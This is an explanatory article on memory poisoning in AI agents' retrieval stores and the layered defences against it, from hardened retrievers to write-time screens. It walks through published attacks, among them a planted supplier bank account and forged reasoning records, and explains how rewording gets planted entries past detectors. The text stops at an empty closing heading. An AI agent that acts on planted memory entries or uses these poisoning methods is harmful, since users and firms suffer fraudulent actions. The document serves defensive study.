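# Layered defences for the retrieval memory of AI agents: how they combine and what they cost

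## How does an agent's retrieval memory work, and how is it poisoned?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, for example by reading email, querying a database, editing files or paying bills. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next and can read only a limited amount of text at once. Many agents therefore have an external memory, a searchable store of facts, past tasks and document passages, from which they retrieve the few items that seem relevant before starting a new task. The method comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using documents found by a search.

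In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a text into the agent's memory store. Days or weeks later, often in another session and sometimes for another user, the agent retrieves the text and acts on it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a filter that checks one exchange at a time never checks the insertion and the later action together.

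### The path of one entry

Suppose a company's agent pays supplier invoices. In March it reads an email in which a supplier, Alder, announces a new bank account, and it saves a note about the change. This note is a memory entry, a stored item that the agent can retrieve later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways an agent comes to write a memory entry. Something the agent reads may explicitly tell it to remember a fact. The developer's standing instructions may tell it to keep whatever looks useful. The agent may have to condense the history of a session that has grown too long. It may also write down the steps of a successful task as a reusable procedure. An instruction specifies what to store only in the first case. In the other three, the model decides, and its choice is typically stored without any check.

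Next, an encoder turns the note into a vector, a list of usually hundreds of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Many agents store each past request with what the agent did about it, and encode only the request. The vector then goes into an index, the data structure that finds the entries nearest to a query. Some indices match keywords instead, and the standard formula for this, BM25, scores entries by the words they share with the query. The encoder and the search procedure together make up the retriever.

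In June an employee asks the agent to pay Alder. The retriever encodes the request as a vector, compares it with the stored vectors and returns the k highest-ranked entries (the top-k). In published tests of agents, k is mostly between 3 and 20. The agent puts these entries before the request, and the language model processes everything as one continuous text. It cannot reliably distinguish the employer's text from a stranger's email.

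### Why a planted entry can outrank a true one

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a query q and an entry e,

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|),

where q · e is the sum of the products of matching components and |q| is the length of q. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Now let the store also hold a planted entry, one that an attacker caused the agent to store in order to change its later behaviour. With invented vectors of three components, and the query "Which account do we pay Alder into?" at (1, 2, 2), the ranking comes out like this:

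| Entry | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: "The account we pay Alder into ends in 9020" | (2, 3, 6) | 20 / (3 × 7) = 0.95 |
| True: "Alder moved banks in March, new details end in 4417" | (2, 1, 2) | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| Unrelated: "Alder's office closes in August" | (2, 2, −1) | 4 / (3 × 3) = 0.44 |

At k = 1 the model receives only the false account number, while at k = 2 it receives both and has to choose. The formula scores relevance and has no term for whether an account is really Alder's. The attacker also has an advantage in wording, having written the planted note to answer June's question, whereas the agent wrote its March note to summarise an email. Some retrievers use the plain product q · e without dividing by the lengths. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods, and its attack worked about equally well with either.

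### Two conditions for success, and how to count it

Zou and colleagues set two conditions for a successful attack. The planted text must reach the top-k results (the retrieval condition), and it must then make the model produce the false answer (the generation condition). They compared attacks on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions answered from Wikipedia, and showed that an attack's success on one condition can differ widely from its success on the other. For each attack, they planted five texts per question, and the retriever returned five texts.

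| What the attacker planted | Planted texts among the top five | Questions answered as the attacker wished |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 100% | 3% |
| Strings of tokens tuned to the encoder | 99% | 1% |
| Text tuned only to steer the language model | 0% | 2% |
| A false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| A false statement joined to the question | 96% | 97% |

The middle column shows the poison share, the fraction of the retrieved top-k that consists of planted entries. The right-hand column shows the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked queries on which the attacker gets the intended result. A low poison share does not guarantee safety, as the fourth row suggests. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one planted text per query, which is at most a fifth of the retrieved texts when k is five, and still reports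 better results than earlier attacks. A larger k does lower the poison share, and the ASR fell when Zou and colleagues retrieved more texts than they had planted.

With agents, the generation condition fails more often. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put one malicious instruction in a tool's output, then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks, using five different memory systems. When the agent retrieved the instruction in a later task, it carried it out only about a quarter of the time with four of the systems and 14% of the time with the fifth, Mem0. Tailoring the instruction's wording to the memory system raised the rate for Letta, one of the four, from 24% to 64%.

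Published ASRs need careful reading because studies use different denominators. Dash and colleagues tested the OpenClaw agent with texts that openly told it to remember something. The instruction ended up in memory in 18.25% of attempts, which they call the ASR. Of those successful writes, 44.23% changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. About 8% of all attempts (18.25% × 44.23%) therefore achieved the attacker's goal, and only this figure fits the definition of ASR above.

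### Three attackers

What an attacker can do depends on their access and knowledge. Some attackers write documents that the agent will read, such as web pages, wiki edits or emails. Others have only a user account and converse with the agent. Still others know the encoder, so they can compute how a text will rank before planting it. These attackers still need a way to plant the text, and they usually have some write access.

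The first study, *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023), assumed that the attacker knows the encoder. It used a computer search to find passages that the encoder places close to many questions at once, most of which read unnaturally. When ten of these passages were placed among 2.6 million and the retriever used the Contriever encoder, at least one appeared in the top 20 results for 98% of questions the attacker had never seen. Other encoders were more resistant, but with 500 planted passages the attack succeeded on at least half the questions for every encoder tested. These figures measure only retrieval, since no language model answered the questions. Under 0.5% of the attacks carried over to a similar encoder, and none worked against an encoder from a different family or against BM25.

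PoisonedRAG considers an attacker who can add documents to the database but cannot see its contents or query the language model. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and in the harder version does not know the encoder either. Five planted texts per question, in a database of 2,681,468, gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% on Natural Questions, and the two other question sets gave 99% and 91%. Knowing the encoder barely helped, because a text that closely matches the question ranks high with any decent encoder. The attack depends on knowing the question in advance, but not its exact wording. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time. Against an agent that searches in several steps, the success rates were 72%, 58% and 52%.

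In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker with more access, who can write to part of the store and knows the encoder. The attack needs a short trigger phrase to appear in the victim's request. They attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-record agent, and their summary reports average success above 80% with planted entries making up less than 0.1% of the store. That figure is close to the retrieval rate of 81.2%, the share of requests for which every retrieved entry was planted. The end-to-end rate, the share of tests in which the attack had its final effect (a collision, for instance), was 62.6%. When retrieval succeeded, the agent took the attacker's chosen action in 59.4% of cases. Multiplying the retrieval and action rates does not give the end-to-end rate. In one configuration, the health-record agent took the chosen action in only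 7.7% of cases where retrieval succeeded but showed the final effect in 68.9% of all tests, so the end-to-end rate may also include failures that the planted action did not cause. Unlike Zhong's passages, the triggers carried over well to other encoders, probably because the same phrase appears in both the request and the planted entry.

MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), requires the least access, since the attacker needs only an ordinary user account. The attacker asks a series of questions that lead the agent to record a false connection in its own reasoning, for example that one patient's data are now stored under another patient's number. A later user who asks about the first patient gets the second patient's prescriptions. Across three agents and four datasets, 98.2% of attempts to inject an entry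 succeeded. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 76.8%, ranging from 57.0% on a hospital database to 98.9% for a shopping agent. The attack depends on users sharing a memory. Giving each user a separate memory would block the direct route, although Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still hijack an account.

### What a full memory changes

Most of these agents started with little in memory. The MINJA experiments began with four entries or none, and mixed the attacker's questions with 30 to 50 ordinary ones. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-record agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. When they first gave the agent six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the ASR fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment was small,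 with only one pair of patients, and its retriever ranked entries by edit distance (the number of single-character changes between two texts) instead of by vectors. The protection also weakened when the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three, and the ASRs were then 38% and 27%.

Yang and colleagues did a broader test with current memory systems and the model GPT-5.6 Luna. They ran the same sequences of tasks twice, once starting with an empty memory and once after the agent had stored about 48 sessions of harmless conversation.

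| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the planted text | Later tasks that carried out the attack | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

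Every figure drops, but four of the five systems remain open to attack. The agents stored the planted text about as often as before, so the improvement comes mainly from competition for places in the top-k. With A-MEM and Memora, the planted text was as dangerous as before once it was retrieved. The last two columns again count the same events against different denominators, which for Memora gives 5% of tasks and 45% of runs. The share of runs is the more relevant figure for a company that fears even one fraudulent payment.

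Legitimate entries help protect a memory by being close to the victim's query, not by sheer number. Zou and colleagues planted five texts in a Wikipedia database of 21 million passages and still got an ASR of 95% on Natural Questions, because none of the existing passages matched the question as closely as a text written for it. Differences in closeness may explain the uneven results when Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100. The ASR fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital database, where questions are short and similar from patient to patient, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on a second, and it hardly changed for the shopping agent. Rates measured on a near-empty memory probably overstate the danger to an agent that has been working for a year. They may still hold for a new agent, or for an older one that has just taken on a new supplier.

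### Where the defences act

Each of the four defences acts at a different point between the arrival of the false account number for Alder and the agent's payment. Write-time screening checks the text before the agent stores it. A hardened retriever encodes and ranks entries so that planted ones should rank lower. Cross-index consensus favours or admits search results that several separately built indices return. Finally, query-time verification checks the retrieved entries before the agent relies on them.

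## Can a retriever be trained to rank planted entries lower?

An encoder learns from examples, which usually consist of a question, a passage that answers it and some passages that do not. Training adjusts the encoder's parameters until it places the question nearer to the right passage than to the wrong ones. Adversarial training includes planted text among the wrong passages, so that the encoder also learns to rank it below a true entry.

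### Finding the worst text and training against it

In its full form, adversarial training is a minimax problem:

min over θ of the average over (q, t) of [ max over a in A of L(θ; q, t, a) ]

Here θ stands for the encoder's parameters, q for a query, t for the true passage and A for the set of texts an attacker could plant. The loss L increases as the planted text a scores higher relative to the true passage. The inner step (max) searches for the text that most misleads the current encoder. The outer step (min) updates the encoder to rank that text below the true passage. The two steps have to alternate because updating the encoder changes which texts mislead it most.

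The inner step is slow because text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so a search has to try out replacements and cannot adjust the text gradually towards the worst case. Zhong and colleagues searched for a passage a with the highest average similarity to a group of n queries, (q₁ · a + … + qₙ · a) / n. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, where one passage of 50 tokens took about four hours on a graphics processor. They cut this to 15 minutes, largely by computing the average query vector once and comparing passages with that. When similarity is a plain dot product, this gives the same result, since the average of the products equals the product with the average. Faster attacks help defenders too, because they need many such passages as training examples.

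Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, skip the search. They write all their planted passages before training begins and do not look for worse ones as the encoder changes. Their triplet loss compares a query, a planted passage and a true one:

loss = max(0, s(q, planted) − s(q, true) + 0.2)

where s is cosine similarity. Suppose that before training the planted passage has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and the true passage 0.78. The loss is 0.80 − 0.78 + 0.2 = 0.22, and the algorithm changes the encoder to reduce it. If the similarities after training are 0.55 and 0.80, the sum is −0.05, the loss is zero and this example no longer changes anything. Ranking the two passages correctly is not enough. With the true passage at 0.80 and the planted one at 0.78, the loss would still be 0.18, because the true passage must lead by at least 0.2.

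### What RAGuard's training achieved

A language model made the planted passages by rewriting true ones in three ways. Fabrications add invented statements, contradictions flip key facts, and reasoning traps insert misleading steps. During training, each rewrite was paired with its original as the wrong passage, so the encoder had to separate two texts that share most of their words. Kumar and colleagues started from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public encoder, and trained it for three passes through the data, in batches of 16, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and passages of at most 256 tokens. Planted passages appeared in 30% of the examples, split evenly between the three types of falsehood. The other examples used a random passage as the wrong one.

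On Natural Questions with 10% poisoning, training lowered the ASR from 10.1% to 7.2%. Recall@5, here the share of queries whose true passage reaches the top five, rose from 25.9% to 31.9%. But this ASR counts only queries for which the retriever found a planted passage at all, and at this level there were 69 of them. The fall is therefore from seven successful attacks to five. Multiplying the published rates by the number of queries gives similar counts for the other levels of poisoning:

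| Poisoning | Queries counted | Successful attacks, ordinary training | Successful attacks, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 (6.1%) | 3 (9.1%) |
| 10% | 69 | 7 (10.1%) | 5 (7.2%) |
| 20% | 139 | 4 (2.9%) | 9 (6.5%) |
| 30% | 190 | 10 (5.3%) | 13 (6.8%) |

In total, attacks succeeded 23 times against the ordinary encoder and 30 times against the adversarially trained one. Kumar and colleagues ran each condition once, and with counts this small the differences could easily be due to chance. Of the four results, only the 10% one favours the training, and it does not show that the training lowers attack success.

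Recall improves more consistently, with gains at every level of poisoning and a smaller one on the unpoisoned database (from 28.2% to 30.1%). However, Kumar and colleagues warn that the encoder may have partly memorised which passages answer the training questions, and they leave a proper test on unseen domains to future work. Their closest test uses NFCorpus, a medical collection, where the ASR was 0.8% before training and 0.7% after. Even without poisoning, the retriever ranked the right passage in the top five for only about 2% of queries there, so the result is weak evidence of how well the training transfers.

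The attacks were also weak, with at most 10% succeeding against the ordinary encoder, compared with 97% for PoisonedRAG on questions from the same source. Kumar and colleagues have not yet tested RAGuard against PoisonedRAG. They rely on a second layer, which checks passages at query time, to stop planted passages that the retriever lets through.

### Broader training and faster attacks

An encoder trained on a fixed set of falsehoods may learn to recognise only that set. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024) describes adversarial training as the standard defence for neural ranking models, and reports that it works against the specific attacks used in training but somewhat reduces search quality. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) found the same loss with conventional adversarial training and proposed a version that better balances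 robustness and search quality.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026), the broadest recent work, trains encoders against misspellings and shuffled words, token swaps chosen with knowledge of the encoder, inserted sentences, and small shifts in the vectors for individual tokens. Training against vector shifts comes closest to the minimax formula. The inner step moves the vectors a limited distance in the direction that raises the loss most, and the outer step trains on the original and shifted versions together. For edited text, the training adds a penalty whenever the edited version scores higher than the original.

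Training against a single type of attack often gave poor protection against others. Combining the methods made the models more robust and improved their ordinary search results, so robustness need not reduce search quality as it did in earlier work. Tamber and colleagues also found that a model can look more robust than it is when the test attack gets too few attempts. Their attacks could run for up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidate texts in each round.

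In one exercise, Tamber and colleagues pasted the query into irrelevant passages and trained the encoder to rank these below the relevant one. This is close to PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker joins a false statement to the victim's question. However, they count an attack on a retriever as successful only when irrelevant text outranks relevant text. That definition does not cover a false account number for Alder, because the false number is relevant to a question about Alder's account.

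Training of this sort needs many attack texts, and *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster way to make them. A small network alters the encoder's vectors for an existing document, which can be changed gradually, and the result is then turned back into text. The altered vectors must stay close to the originals but decode into different words. The resulting text is mostly nonsense, but the encoder represents it much like the original document. Each text takes under two minutes, about a quarter of the time of the fastest token-swapping method on the same hardware. At that rate, 7,000 texts take at most 233 hours of computing, compared with 28,000 hours if each took four hours.

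Li and colleagues then trained an encoder called SimLM on 7,000 such texts, each paired with the document it imitates. Their attack's success rate fell on all six test collections, by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, so a rate of 50% would fall to about 46%. Search quality rose by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it mainly shows that training on thousands of generated attacks is practical.

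### Some encoders are harder to fool than others

The choice of encoder has so far mattered much more than adversarial training. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) compared eight encoders, six built from large language models and two (Contriever and BGE-M3) of the older, smaller type. The researchers used a faster version of Zhong's attack with full knowledge of each encoder, and planted 50 passages in collections of millions. The table gives the share of unseen queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20. MS MARCO's queries are web searches, and HotpotQA's questions need facts from more than one passage.

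| Encoder | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |

Contriever does badly partly because it ranks by the plain dot product q · e, which an attacker can raise by making the planted vector longer. Larger encoders also seem to do better. On HotpotQA the rate fell from 25.1% for the smallest Qwen3 encoder (0.6 billion parameters) to 11.0% for the largest (8 billion), although on Natural Questions the middle size did slightly better than the largest. Li and colleagues could not explain GTE's zeros. GTE's training details are not public, and giving a small Qwen3 encoder two properties that might explain the zeros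 made it no more robust overall.

Li and colleagues also took the passages made for each encoder and planted them in the collections of the other seven. Fewer than 1% of queries retrieved one for any pair of encoders, even those involving Contriever. An attacker who does not know the encoder therefore gains almost nothing from this attack. An attacker could first train a copy of the target encoder and attack the copy, but they did not test this.

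These figures apply only to strings of mixed-up tokens. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, tried other kinds of planted text on GTE Large, an older model in the GTE series. Token swapping got a malicious document retrieved for 10% of Natural Questions queries. Adding the query to the document raised this to 63%, and a fluent paraphrase, written by a language model trained for the purpose, reached 70%. Against another encoder, Multilingual E5, the success rate of token swapping rose from 16% after 30 rounds of search to 90% after 100.

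### Hardening without retraining

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that do not change the encoder's parameters. Both assume that the attacker starts with a document that would not normally match the query and adds something to make it rank highly.

RAGPart cuts each document into N fragments before indexing, encodes each fragment separately and then averages the vectors of every possible combination of k fragments. With N = 5 and k = 3, each document has ten averaged vectors, which go into ten separate databases. At query time each database returns a list of top results, and the documents that appear in the most lists go to the language model. A fragment of a legitimate document usually resembles the whole, so the averages stay close to the query. An attacker's addition may affect only one or two fragments, and averaging dilutes it.

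Suppose two of the five fragments contain the addition. Of the ten combinations, one contains neither fragment, six contain exactly one and three contain both. If a combination misleads the search only when it contains both, the attacker controls three of the ten databases and loses a majority vote. If RAGPart had joined the fragments as text before encoding them, a single bad fragment could spoil a combination, and the attacker would control nine. With three bad fragments, the attacker controls seven even under RAGPart. The argument assumes that one bad fragment does no harm, and it gives no guarantee when the system passes on several documents instead of only the top one.

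At query time, RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs. It hides a few tokens of each document at a time and measures the document's similarity to the query again. If hiding some tokens lowers the similarity by more than a set threshold, RAGMask deletes them as suspicious. It then encodes the cleaned documents, ranks them again and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

The next table shows results on Natural Questions against the fluent paraphrases, the strongest attack for all four encoders. ASR here is the share of queries that retrieve at least one malicious document, with no language model involved. The right-hand column gives the share of queries that retrieve at least one relevant document without an attack. Each cell lists results for no defence, RAGPart (N = 5, k = 3) and RAGMask.

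| Encoder | ASR: none / RAGPart / RAGMask | Relevant document found: none / RAGPart / RAGMask |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91% / 6% / 8% | 78% / 54% / 69% |
| ANCE | 79% / 3% / 8% | 55% / 18% / 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 81% / 7% / 4% | 94% / 76% / 80% |
| GTE Large | 70% / 5% / 7% | 69% / 49% / 59% |

Both defences cut the ASR to 8% or less, a far larger effect than any of the adversarial training above. Pathmanathan and colleagues say that the defences preserve usefulness, but the right-hand column shows the average share of queries with a relevant document falling from 74% to 49% with RAGPart and to 61% with RAGMask. RAGMask also used different settings in the two tests, hiding ten tokens at a time in the attack test and one at a time in the usefulness test.

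A separate experiment on financial questions measured the ASR and retrieval quality at the same settings. RAGMask's strictest threshold cut the ASR from 95% to 7%, but it also cut the share of queries with a relevant document from 74% to 66%. A looser threshold kept that share at 73% with an ASR of 28%, and the next one lost no relevant documents but left the ASR at 49%. Deleting the words that make a document match a query also damages legitimate documents, because they match for the same reason.

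### Can an encoder recognise a fluent falsehood?

The false note about Alder needs no odd tokens or added text, because its ordinary meaning already matches the question. Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that their defences cannot stop such an entry. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage could reject a document that says the capital of France is Berlin, since encoders learn similarity of meaning, not truth. Attackers are already moving towards entries that read naturally. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) presents an attack designed to produce fluent documents that filters and people are less likely to flag. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that filters can easily remove the incoherent passages of earlier attacks, and tests its defence against contradictions that a language model wrote to fit the context.

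Encoders are poor at telling true text from false. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) tested 12 retrieval models and the language models they were built from. Each model had to choose the true continuation of a text from four options, where the false ones differed by a single error. The original language models were typically right 60–70% of the time. The encoders were right 25–35% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. When Wu and colleagues reworded the true continuations to look less like the opening text, one encoder and one ranking model each kept only about 30% of the answers they had previously got right. A retriever may therefore rank the March note about Alder low even though it is true, because its wording does not resemble June's question.

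Encoders have other biases that an attacker can exploit by controlling the length, wording and word placement of a planted entry. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that they give higher scores to short documents, documents with the relevant words near the start and documents that repeat the query's wording, sometimes ranking them above documents that contain the answer.

The best counter-argument is that nobody trained these encoders to favour true passages over false ones. Wu and colleagues call for such training, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest adding misleading passages as harder training examples. RAGuard does roughly this, with the inconclusive results described above. Kumar and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to tell the rewritten passages from the originals by their text alone. It caught only about 23% of the rewrites, which suggests that a careful falsehood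 is hard to detect from its wording.

Training might still teach an encoder well-known facts, such as the capital of France, because the original language models already contain many of them. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) found that eight encoders favoured passages naming an answer the model already rated as likely, which is some sign that encoders use such knowledge. But they favoured these passages even when the passages stated the wrong relation, and they ranked valid but less familiar answers lower.

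An agent's memory is mostly facts that no model saw in training, and some of those facts change. Suppose the company trains its encoder with the note ending in 4417 as the true passage and the one ending in 9020 as the planted one. The encoder may learn to favour 4417, and if Alder changes banks again in September, the new, correct note could rank below the old one.

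## What can be caught before an entry is stored?

An agent can inspect a note about Alder before storing it, instead of relying on the retriever to rank it correctly later. The detection rate of such a write-time screen is the share of planted entries it rejects, and the false-removal rate is the share of legitimate entries it rejects. A screen that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate, so neither rate is much use alone.

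### Rules that look for patterns

The simplest screens search for suspicious words such as "ignore" or "bypass". *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) tested a set of pattern rules on planted entries from three attacks. The rules caught 60% of AgentPoison's entries, 40% of MINJA's and 80% of those from InjecMEM, an attack that needs only one interaction with the agent. They also rejected 10% of legitimate entries.

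Attackers can avoid such words. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called FARMA that forges the agent's records of its own reasoning. A forged record might state that the finance department has already confirmed Alder's new account, so the agent skips the check. Further forged records then cite the first as precedent. The attacker needs write access to the memory and must know the format of the agent's records.

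Their defence, SENTINEL, runs cheap checks first and passes on only the entries that survive:

1. A keyword filter rejects entries with openly malicious words.
2. A labelling step gives each entry a taint score based on its declared source: 0 for the agent itself, 0.4 for tools and outside sources, and 1 for unknown sources.
3. A threshold rejects entries whose taint score is too high.
4. A second phrase list, together with a risk score computed from the taint, rejects further entries.
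5. The Reasoning Guard examines any remaining entry that resembles a record of reasoning.

FARMA's entries falsely name the agent as their source, so they get a taint score of 0 and pass the first four checks. The Reasoning Guard looks for five signs of forgery: a reasoning record from an outside source, a claim to more past cases than the memory holds, many stock phrases from decision logs, a claim of perfect success over many cases, and a formulaic opening. Each sign gets a value s between 0 and 1, and the Guard rejects the entry if

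F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) > 0.5.

At least three signs must be present, which protects legitimate records that show one or two by chance. In the current version, only the keyword filter and the Reasoning Guard run when the agent writes an entry.

Without a defence, the FARMA attack made a health-record agent import patient data unchecked in all 50 trials with each of three language models. SENTINEL cut this to zero. It also reduced the attack success rate from 52% to 6% for a question-answering agent and from 48% to zero for a shopping agent. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 legitimate reasoning records, so it probably wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of such records. Removing its Reasoning Guard returned the attack success rate for the health-record agent to 100%, while removing any other single layer left it at zero.

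These results mostly show that the Guard detects the text it was built to detect. Karamchandani and colleagues drew up its phrase list from FARMA's templates, then tested the Guard on entries made from those same templates. In a preliminary test, the Guard gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased to avoid them.

### A language model as judge

A language model can judge an entry by its meaning instead of matching phrases. The system asks the model whether a candidate entry is legitimate or planted, and rejects the entry if the model is confident enough that it is planted. Gowda tried this with GPT-4o-mini on 20 planted and 50 legitimate entries for each of the three attacks. The model caught every planted entry and rejected no legitimate ones, but it took over a second per entry.

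The test was easy because the planted entries contained explicit commands, such as an order to override all safety checks. Gowda expects that rewording these commands to look innocuous could fool the model. An entry that gives a false account number needs no command, and a model that has never seen Alder's bank details cannot tell from the note whether 9020 or 4417 is correct.

A language model can also make an entry harmless without judging whether it is malicious. Mem0 has a model rewrite each entry before storing it, and Gowda compared this with a store that keeps the original text. AgentPoison's entries reached the top five for every targeted query in the plain store and for none in Mem0, because the rewriting removed the wording that the attack had tuned to the encoder. The rate for MINJA fell from 14% to zero, but the rate for InjecMEM, which uses ordinary phrases, fell only from 7%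 to 5%. Rewriting can also leave an entry's message intact, and in the MemoryDojo tests described earlier, agents using Mem0 still often retrieved the planted instruction.

### Anomaly scores in vector space

A planted entry must lie close to the victim's query, or the agent will never retrieve it. Gowda's own screen, MEMSAD, treats unusual closeness as a warning sign. It keeps a list H of recent queries and scores each candidate entry c by averaging its similarity to the closest query with its mean similarity to all of them:

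s(c) = ½ × max over q in H of cos(c, q) + ½ × mean over q in H of cos(c, q)

MEMSAD then computes the same score for a sample of trusted entries, 50 in the main tests. If these scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it rejects any candidate with

s(c) > μ + κσ,

where κ sets how strict the screen is. Gowda mostly uses κ = 2.

Suppose the trusted entries' scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the threshold is 0.50. The planted note "The account we pay Alder into ends in 9020" has a similarity of 0.95 to June's question and averages 0.15 over all recent queries. Its score is 0.55, so MEMSAD rejects it. If nobody has asked about Alder's account lately, the closest query might have a similarity of only 0.60. The note would then score about 0.38 and enter the memory. A true note with the same wording would score the same in both cases.

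Gowda also offers a guarantee. If the score used only the closest query, it would equal the similarity that decides the entry's rank, so an attacker who shifted the vector slightly to lower one would lower the other equally. The averaged score keeps a looser form of this link. According to the guarantee, MEMSAD is certain to reject a planted entry c aimed at the query q* if

cos(c, q*) − (highest similarity of any trusted entry to q*) > κσ + η,

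where η is the largest error in the estimated threshold. The query q* must be among the recent ones, and the guarantee lapses if a colluding user has distorted that list.

The proof also assumes that the trusted entry closest to q* scores about as high as the threshold, which may not be true. Suppose ordinary entries match recent queries so well that the threshold is 0.60, but no trusted entry has a similarity above 0.30 to the question about Alder's account. The gap is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, far more than the condition requires. The planted note still scores 0.55, which is below the threshold, so MEMSAD stores it. The guarantee can therefore fail for a new supplier if the memory holds little about it.

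In the main test, on a store of 1,000 synthetic entries, MEMSAD caught 40% of MINJA's entries and 20% of InjecMEM's with no false removals. It caught all of AgentPoison's entries when the list of queries contained the attacker's trigger phrase, and none when it did not. A defender will rarely know the trigger in advance, so the second result is the more realistic one. A smaller store of 200 entries shows the effect of κ:

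| κ | MINJA entries caught | InjecMEM entries caught | False removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 80% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Detection of MINJA at κ = 2 ranges from 40% to 100% across Gowda's experiments, some of which used only five planted entries. The false removal rate depends heavily on the choice of queries. In a separate test, it was 9% to 14% with queries from the agent's own field, 37% when only half the queries came from that field, and above 95% with random queries. An agent that takes on new kinds of work would need a new sample of queries.

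MEMSAD is also weak against rewording. The guarantee covers small, gradual shifts of the vector, but replacing a word changes the text abruptly. An attacker who knew the threshold swapped four or five words per entry for synonyms and got 80% to 100% of entries past MEMSAD without reducing retrieval. In another of Gowda's experiments, MEMSAD still caught 80% of MINJA's entries after rewording, but none of InjecMEM's. Adding a check on letter sequences raised the figure for InjecMEM to 40%.

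### Trust scores and their thresholds

A trust score combines several checks into one number, and the agent stores only entries that score above a threshold. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues built a screen of this kind for health-record agents. A guard model first rates the agent's output for safe code, relevance to the question and a correct answer. The screen then adjusts that rating by comparing the answer with the dataset's answer key and checking for dangerous code or phrases that redirect one patient's number to another's. It can also run the code again in isolation. A working hospital agent would have no answer key, so the screen had more help in the test than it would in normal use.

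In one test, two agents, each using one model as both agent and guard, received 101 poisoned queries. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate entries reached the trust-scoring step. All scored 0.4 or less, and the screen rejected every one, including the harmless ones, which left the memory empty. Only two of the rejected entries were poisoned queries, and an earlier check probably stopped many of the other poisoned queries. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the screen stored 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of them were poisoned.

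Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that such a screen needs a carefully calibrated threshold, but calibration could not have fixed the Gemini run. No candidate scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so every threshold in that range would have let in the same 54 poisoned entries. The scores themselves were wrong, because the model rated well-phrased attacks as highly as true records.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found the same weakness in a system that estimates reliability from how certain a statement sounds. A confidently worded planted entry received a reliability score of 0.96 out of 1. Singh's remedy is to cap the score according to how much the system trusts the entry's source.

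### Records that look harmless one at a time

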